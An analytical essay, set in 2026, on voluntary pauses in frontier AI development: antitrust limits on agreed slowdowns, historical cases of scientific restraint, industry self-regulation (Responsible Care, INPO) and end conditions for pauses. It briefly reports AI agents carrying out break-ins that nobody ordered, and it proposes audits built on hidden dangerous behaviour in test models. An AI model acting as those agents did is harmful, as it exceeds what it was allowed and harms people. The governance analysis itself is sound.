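On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. The accord does not limit the pace of development, and it has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It resembles the 2023 commitments but improves on them because somebody outside each company is supposed to check.

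Trump opposes such limits. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that after Amodei's September essay, Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX". Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* attributes his rejection of a slowdown to fear of losing ground to China. China's government has not welcomed the plan either. The state newspaper China Daily complained that Amodei was writing the rules of a club before announcing the guest list, and his essay did call for tighter limits on AI chip exports to China.

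The summer's incidents count against Mark Zuckerberg's argument that commercial and legal incentives make coordination unnecessary, because those incentives existed in July and did not prevent the break-ins. But the same incentives may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work so quickly afterwards.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used to train AI, criticized Amodei's position in June 2025, before the pacing debate began. At a technology conference in Paris, he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said and accused him of thinking AI is so dangerous that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic denied that Amodei had claimed this. Huang argued that developers make a technology safe by working on it in the open, as medical researchers do. But openness helps more against accidents than against misuse. Nvidia also has an interest in avoiding a slowdown,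 which could reduce demand for its chips.

Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Lifland wants an immediate pause in AI research to gain time and to show China that America is serious about an international agreement. He would resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe would require slowing down for many years, far longer than America's lead. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The two disagree mainly about how quickly safety research can succeed and whether China would negotiate.

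### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

A company may lawfully slow down on its own, but it takes a legal risk if it agrees with its competitors to do so. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies that agree to produce less usually harm their customers, who pay more or get worse products. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could see an agreement to slow down AI as a deal between competitors to restrict output or innovation.

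Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal in themselves, regardless of any benefits. They judge others by the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A joint safety test would probably get this more lenient treatment. An agreement not to train better models is closer to the kind that courts condemn outright.

Even under the rule of reason, safety may not justify an agreement between AI companies. In 1978 a society of American engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court, arguing that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected the argument because judges applying the rule of reason consider how an agreement affects competition, and an industry may not decide for itself that competition is bad for the public. AI companies could reply that unsafe products harm customers too, but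 they would have to persuade a judge. A company that lost could face heavy fines and owe private plaintiffs three times their losses.

European law creates a similar difficulty. Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, discusses a car emissions case as a precedent. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI companies would be holding back a technology that might endanger the public rather than one that protects it. In both cases, though, the question is whether competitors may decide together how fast a technology improves.

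Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that four AI users in Florida and California have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions, and they trace the alleged coordination to the July statement. The plaintiffs accept that AI development needs to slow down for safety, but object to powerful companies arranging it privately. The public evidence for an agreement seems weak, because the executives endorsed a general idea and named no speed or date. A lawsuit can still discourage companies from discussing anything more specific.

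Some companies would stop only if others did. Lawfare quotes a leading developer as expecting to "slow down or temporarily pause" if its rivals verifiably did the same. To carry out such an offer, the companies would need to agree on what to stop and how to check that everyone had stopped, and those discussions could be used against them in court.

There are several possible remedies:

- Congress could exempt safety discussions from competition law. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, writes that Amodei asked for a waiver so that laboratories could discuss joint limits on pace, and that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed versions of the idea within hours. An existing exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks could serve as a model.
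- Congress could widen the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. It guarantees registered joint research the rule of reason and limits damages to actual losses, but it generally does not protect agreements that restrict what members research elsewhere.
- The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission could announce that they will judge honest safety cooperation by the rule of reason, as Lawfare proposes. This would not bind private plaintiffs.
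- Congress could set the pace by law. Companies that obeyed it would not need an agreement, and American law generally lets competitors lobby for legislation together.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. A broad exemption would indeed let companies discuss much more than safety, including when to release products. Congress could reduce that danger by limiting the exemption to named subjects, requiring an official to attend the discussions, and setting an end date. Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to start giving the public more confidence in its safety work. That is true of embedded evaluators and published test results, which a company can introduce on its own, but not of an agreed limit on training.

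## The conditions under which restraint held or failed

AI companies have so far held back for weeks at a time, each on its own terms. Biologists, physicists and cryptographers sometimes showed more restraint. The table compares the main cases by eight conditions that might explain the difference. A question mark means the evidence is thin or the answer depends heavily on judgement.

| Case | Capable actors | Control by a few funders | Cost of holding back | Concrete danger | Visible breaches | Threat of regulation | Safer substitute | Stated end | Result |
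|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular assemblers, from 2000 | None | Yes? | Low? | Disputed | No? | Weak? | Yes? | No | Never tested |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Few | Yes | Low | Partly | Mostly | Growing | Yes | Yes | Held |
| H5N1 experiments, 2012–13 | Few | Yes? | Low at first? | Yes | Mostly? | Yes? | Partial? | Yes, then extended | Held, without lasting agreement |
| Fission papers, early 1939 | Few | No | High | Partly | Yes | No | Delayed printing | Vague | Failed |
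| American fission papers, 1940 | Few | No, but few journals | Moderate | Yes | Yes | Weak? | Delayed printing | Vague | Held |
| Cryptography papers, 1980s | Dozens, then many | Partly | Low | No? | Yes | Weak? | Edited papers | No | Held for about a decade |
| Embryo editing, 2015–18 | Many | No | Low for most | Yes | Too late | Weak | Yes | Vague | Broken |
| Solar geoengineering | Many | Partly | Disputed | Partly | Usually | Mixed? | Partial? | No | Mostly held |
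| Mirror life, from 2024 | None yet | Yes? | Low? | Yes? | Unknown | Yes? | Yes? | Evidence of safety | Not yet tested |
| Frontier AI, late 2026 | Few, with others close behind | No | High | Partly | Partly | Uncertain | Partial | Sometimes | Short pauses by single companies |

Ten rows are too few to show which of the eight conditions mattered most, especially as several tend to occur together. The two fission rows come closest to a fair comparison, because they involved many of the same physicists and journals. But by June 1940 war had made the danger easier to imagine, the French were no longer part of the arrangement, and a committee was checking papers before printing. Any of these changes could explain why restraint held the second time.

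### Capable actors and points of control

Restraint is more likely to hold when few actors can do the work, because each additional one may misjudge or ignore the danger, and because a small group can negotiate more easily. The best support for this is the flu pause of 2012, which 39 researchers announced and of which no breach became public. Small numbers are not enough, however. Only a few laboratories could do the fission experiments in 1939, and one refusal still ended the plan to withhold their results.

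Few companies train the most capable AI models, but others are close behind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimated that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The researchers work at the institute Yudkowsky founded and want a worldwide halt, so they have a reason to stress the weakness of partial pauses.

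A single defector might also matter more in AI than in nuclear power. AI Impacts points out that two nuclear power stations produce about twice as much dangerous waste as one, whereas one sufficiently powerful AI system might endanger everyone. If so, a level of compliance that would be impressive in the nuclear industry could still be too low for AI.

A funder can stop a project before it starts by withholding money. The NIH's rules on recombinant DNA are the clearest example, because hardly any American university laboratory could do without the agency's grants. Private companies didn't need those grants yet seem to have followed the same rules, so funders' control is useful but not always necessary.

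AI companies raise money from many investors and customers, and no small group of them could impose restraint. Computer chips may be a better point of control. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found that effective controls mostly apply to physical things. President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten have ever acquired them. Governments could monitor bomb materials, weapons tests and missiles. They had much less success controlling encryption software, and determined users abroad obtained it anyway.

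A trained AI model is as easy to copy as any software, but training one at the frontier takes thousands of specialised chips. Scher and colleagues propose forbidding anyone to keep more than 16 leading chips of the time, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings. No authority has the power to do this today, and a government would have to impose the limit, so the restraint would no longer be voluntary. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It lists several differences between the two fields that would make such control harder, including the role of private developers and continuing disagreement about the risks.

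### Costs and substitutes

People hold back more readily when they lose little by it. Mirror life is the clearest example, since the scientists who gave it up could continue most of their other work. Solar geoengineering is a less obvious example, but a country that paid for it could not keep the benefits to itself, so it would lose less by holding back.

Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, are a stronger counterexample. AI Impacts estimates that such trials might have brought Covid-19 vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. The first took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. AI Impacts explains this partly by the fact that people blame regulators for approving something harmful but give them little credit for approving something useful. Restraint can therefore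 last despite large losses when the people who decide on it do not bear those losses, whereas AI companies that choose restraint lose sales themselves.

Researchers give up less by holding back if they can reach the same goal with a safer method, as recombinant DNA researchers could with weakened bacteria. But a safer method does not help if somebody wants to be the first to use the dangerous one. He Jiankui edited embryos although doctors already had a safer way to protect the children from HIV.

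During a pause, AI customers could keep using existing models, and many would lose little over a few months. A developer that needs a better model to overtake a rival could not make do with an existing one. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose would preserve current uses of AI but forbid new training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. They estimate that DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about four times that many. The limit would therefore keep developers below a level that several have already passed, although better methods would let them do more with the same computing power.

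### A concrete danger and a stated end

When a warning explains step by step what would go wrong, researchers can check it and limit their restraint to the experiments that matter. The mirror life warning persuaded several sceptics because it described how a mirror bacterium might escape particular immune defences. The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA is a partial counterexample. Berg's committee admitted that the danger was only potential, but it said exactly which experiments it wanted to stop. A precise list of experiments to avoid may matter more for compliance than certainty about the harm.

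Vermeer wrote in 2024 that scenarios of AI catastrophe lacked the detail and rigour of those for nuclear war. In the break-ins of 2026, AI agents did harm that nobody had ordered. These cases make the danger more concrete, but a break-in is still a long way from a worldwide disaster, and experts disagree about how likely each step between them is.

Incidents can also affect opinion in ways that are hard to predict. AI Impacts notes that the Chernobyl disaster was a good argument for designing reactors responsibly, but much of the public took it as a reason to abolish nuclear power. A serious AI accident might likewise lead to restrictions that have little to do with its cause.

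A stated end makes restraint easier to accept because it limits what people give up. Biologists in 1974 knew that a conference would reconsider the moratorium within months. The mirror life campaign has won support without an end date, but its supporters had little reason to want one. Among AI companies, Anthropic gave January as the earliest date for resuming its postponed training, while OpenAI tied the end of its September pause to its own confidence in new safeguards.

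### Visible breaches and the threat of regulation

Researchers can break a promise of restraint more easily when nobody is likely to notice. During the 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments, biologists could not gain credit for a forbidden experiment without revealing it. But visibility helps only if someone who has the information is willing and able to act on it. Several scientists knew about He Jiankui's plan to edit human embryos, and none raised a public alarm.

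AI training is hard to observe from outside. AI Impacts notes that a nuclear power station is recognisable early in its construction, whereas a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine. Scher and colleagues think inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit could see much more than outsiders, but they work by invitation. *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), a proposal by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that without outside assurance the minimum standard of safety depends on developers' promises.

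The threat of a law makes voluntary rules more attractive, because a company that refuses them may face a law it likes even less. Fear of legislation helped unite the scientists at Asilomar. But American physicists censored themselves in 1940 without any such threat, so a strong common purpose can sometimes take its place.

The threat of legislation is real in AI, but nobody knows what form a law would take. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a White House executive order, a bipartisan draft bill and OpenAI's own plan for federal rules, which all appeared in early June. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) calls for a national framework based on state laws and a stronger federal AI safety body. President Trump opposes limits on the pace of development, so companies may expect a law about testing and reporting more than one that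 would slow them down.

An industry can also set up a voluntary programme mainly to avoid regulation. Jennifer Nash found that American trade associations imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and the government distrusted. The two best-known programmes of this kind, in chemicals and nuclear power, had very different results.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

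A leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Most Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another, and the share who viewed the industry favourably fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In October 1989 the main American trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada, and made it a condition of membership.

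Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered procedures but set no limits on pollution. A company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by redesigning a factory or by using less office paper. Its chief executive signed an annual self-assessment, which no outsider had to verify. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never done so for poor performance.

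King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that factories had to report to the Environmental Protection Agency. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of business, so that making a dirty product did not by itself count against a firm.

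Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join the programme. Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, but that test relied on only the few firms that joined or left after 1990. Their data therefore provide no evidence that membership helped and only weak evidence that it did harm.

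The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, improvement sped up among companies outside Responsible Care, while members went on improving at about their old rate, so the industry-wide drop is not good evidence that the program worked.

Members may have looked dirtier than they were because they reported their emissions more carefully. The study also did not measure accidents. Still, a longer comparison, from 1988 to 2001, supports the same conclusion. Members' plants released about 16 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than similar plants, after allowing for which firms chose to join.

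Two problems familiar to economists could explain the result. In *adverse selection*, the worst performers join a programme because they have the most to gain from its good name. In *moral hazard*, members make less effort once they have that protection, because nobody checks what they do. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds a third, *free riding*, in which a firm benefits from the industry's better reputation without doing its share.

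### The nuclear operators' institute

In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, in addition to obeying stricter government rules. Two months later, in December, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* draws on more than a hundred interviews to describe the very poor safety practices before the accident and how INPO helped change them. The title means that an accident at one company's reactor could ruin all the companies.

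The national commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. INPO then sent teams of about 20 people to inspect each of the 66 US nuclear sites every two years. An inspection took five to six weeks, including two on site. The teams included staff from other companies, who could recognise poor practices and bring good ones back to their own companies.

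INPO graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 operating companies in a private room and showed them every grade. An executive whose plant had scored 4 had to explain why at the meeting. A plant graded 5 had to shut down, though no site had received that grade since the late 1980s. The industry's insurer also saw the grades and charged less to insure plants with good grades.

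INPO showed its power at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where its inspectors found serious problems from 1984 onwards, including workers asleep on duty. INPO complained repeatedly to the owner, Philadelphia Electric. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, then ordered the plant to shut down. In 1988 INPO criticised the company's recovery plan so harshly that several senior executives lost their jobs.

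American reactors had fewer emergency shutdowns over the following decades, and according to the oil spill inquiry, the rate of radiation accidents fell to about a sixth of its level in the 1980s. This is weaker evidence than King and Lenox's, because every nuclear operator belonged to INPO, leaving no non-members for comparison. New government rules, better equipment and experience could account for part of the improvement. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has also questioned how impartial INPO can be when the industry funds it.

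### Inspection and sanctions

The most obvious difference between the two programmes is inspection. INPO sent experts to each nuclear plant, while Responsible Care asked chemical companies to assess themselves. A bad INPO assessment could also bring pressure from the regulator, the insurer and other chief executives, whereas a bad assessment under Responsible Care led to little more than an offer of help.

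King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can impose penalties. Insiders may use penalties against competitors or be too friendly with them to impose any, and competition law limits what a trade association may do to its members. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), King likewise concludes that effective programmes depend on pressure from governments or campaigners and often use third parties to check compliance.

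Other differences between the nuclear and chemical industries may have mattered as much. The nuclear industry had far fewer companies, which ran similar equipment at fixed sites, and government regulation reduced the competition between them. Nuclear companies also feared another accident, whereas chemical companies mainly wanted to protect their reputation, which they could do through advertising as well as by cutting pollution. Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered.

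The oil spill commission cites a more favourable analysis of Responsible Care, in which executives of leading firms pressed laggards at industry meetings. Such pressure may have occurred, but King and Lenox's figures suggest that it was not enough. The commission concluded that self-policing can supplement a regulator but not replace one. One of its examples is an American programme begun in 2004 that let large investment banks assess their own risks. The chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission closed it four years later, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

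Frontier AI companies are few, like nuclear operators, but they compete as fiercely as chemical companies. The outside auditors in the White House accord and the evaluators inside laboratories could provide the inspections that Responsible Care lacked. But no American regulator can shut down a dangerous AI project as the NRC could shut down Peach Bottom. An institute like INPO would also have to persuade AI companies to show their methods to a rival's staff, and the commission foresaw the same difficulty with oil companies.

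Recruiting newcomers could be another problem. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that several nuclear start-ups are reluctant to join INPO. If an institute with more than four decades of influence has trouble recruiting new companies, an AI institute founded by today's leading companies could not count on their future competitors to join.

Without the emissions data that the law made factories publish, King and Lenox could not have discovered that Responsible Care was not working. AI companies publish nothing as complete about dangerous behaviour or near misses. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants developers to report to the government every quarter on how far AI is automating their research, and within four business days when something important changes. Those reports would be confidential, so they would inform a regulator, but independent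 researchers could not use them to run a test like King and Lenox's.

### Technologies that people forget

The table lists only well-known warnings, so it may misrepresent how often restraint works. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas collected dozens of technologies that people delayed or abandoned. Countries began or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and most ended without a bomb. The physicist Edward Teller's idea for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima never got past the design stage. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up weapons designed to scatter radioactive dust.

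Maas argues that people underestimate restraint because weapons that were never built are less memorable than those that were. People may also wrongly assume that a country gave up a technology because it would never have worked. But they may make the opposite mistake and see restraint when a government abandons a project because it is expensive and unpromising.

A made-up example shows how much these mistakes could matter. Suppose inventors propose 100 dangerous technologies, build 60 and abandon 40. If historians remember all 60 but only ten of the 40, they will count ten cases of restraint out of 70, or 14 per cent, when the true rate of abandonment is 40 per cent. But if 30 of the 40 abandoned technologies would never have worked, only ten of the 70 workable ones were cases of restraint, which is again 14 per cent. The two errors cancel out here, but nobody has the figures to tell which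 is larger in reality.

The technologies on Maas's list were delayed or abandoned for many reasons. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as risky, and infighting delayed India's nuclear weapons programme. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Maas finds real concern about risk, treaties or public opinion in only a few cases. His survey is good evidence that promising technologies do not always get built, but much weaker evidence that warnings stop them.

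AI Impacts is unsure who would have profited from geoengineering, and the same doubt applies to nuclear power and challenge trials. Restraint is weaker evidence that actors can resist temptation when they had less to gain. AI Impacts expects AI companies to keep more of the value they create than the builders of nuclear power stations could.

Maas also found that a country or company could more easily give up a technology on its own when the project needed many years of work before it could earn anything, when a single institution owned it and could cancel it, or when the public disliked it. In 2022 he judged that AI had these features weakly or not at all. Public hostility to AI has grown since then, but every new model can still earn money long before anyone builds superintelligence.

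### When the danger proves small

Restraint can also do harm when the danger turns out to be small. AI Impacts reports that safety rules made American nuclear power stations about ten times as expensive to build, and that restrictions on nuclear power have sometimes cost countries tens of billions of dollars and led to thousands of deaths a year. Most of those deaths were from air pollution that more nuclear power would have prevented. Because companies built fewer reactors, they also had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely. These figures depend on disputed judgements about radiation and on what countries would have built instead, and some of the rules presumably prevented accidents.

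American export controls on encryption show that caution can damage what it is meant to protect. Vermeer describes how the controls encouraged software makers to include deliberately weak encryption for foreign customers. In 2023, security experts were still finding the resulting flaws, in a radio standard used by public safety organisations. These controls were legal, but a voluntary agreement to keep encryption weak could have done the same damage.

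A precaution may have been sensible even if the danger never appears. Suppose pausing a line of medical research for a year would delay treatments, and 3,000 people would die as a result. Scientists think there is a 1 per cent chance that the research has a hidden danger that would kill a million people. If the danger exists, a year of safety tests has a 50 per cent chance of finding it in time to prevent the disaster. The pause would save an expected 5,000 lives (1 per cent × 50 per cent × 1 million), which is more than the 3,000 lost, so it is worthwhile. Yet there is a 99 per cent chance that the danger does not exist, in which case the 3,000 people would still die and the pause would have prevented no disaster.

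If the tests find nothing, the chance that the danger exists falls to about 0.5 per cent. A second year of tests would save about 2,500 lives on average but lose another 3,000, so the research should resume. If the danger could kill 100 million people, the same reasoning would justify eight years of tests. These figures hold only if the laboratories use the time for tests.

The result depends heavily on the initial estimate of the chance of danger. If that chance were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the first year of the pause would save only 500 lives on average, and the pause would do more harm than good. This is a reason to spend the early part of any pause on improving the estimate.

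### A reasonable end condition

In principle, a pause should end when waiting longer would do more harm than it is likely to prevent. Researchers will seldom have figures as neat as those in the example, so they need a condition that is easier to apply. That condition should include a test, a person or group to judge the result, and a date for deciding whether to continue the pause.

The 1974 moratorium came close to naming both a test and a judge for ending the pause, with a conference to decide whether the work could resume safely. The 2015 condition for embryo editing, "broad societal consensus", named neither. A statement that tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025 had the same flaw. Scher and colleagues report that it called for a ban on superintelligence until most scientists agreed that developers could build it safely and keep control of it, and the public firmly supported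 building it.

A more practical condition for a pause on a class of AI training could be a set of tests run by evaluators whom the companies did not choose. The evaluators might hide dangerous behaviour in 100 test models and require developers to find it in at least 95. They might also hire a team to try to steal a model's weights. The pause could lapse after six months unless the evaluators reported that the companies had failed. Passing would not prove that developers could find a fault nobody had thought to plant, but the tests would give companies a clear reason to use the six months well.

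An automatic end protects researchers from a pause that continues only because nobody wants the blame for lifting it. An automatic end is harder to defend if the disaster would be irreversible, since the evaluators might need more time. In that case, the pause could continue by default, with the evaluators required to publish their evidence at each review. Scher and colleagues want a halt to last until researchers have solved the critical problems of alignment, potentially for decades. A company that expects to solve those problems in months would not agree to the same terms, so the two sides would first have to settle what counts as solving them.
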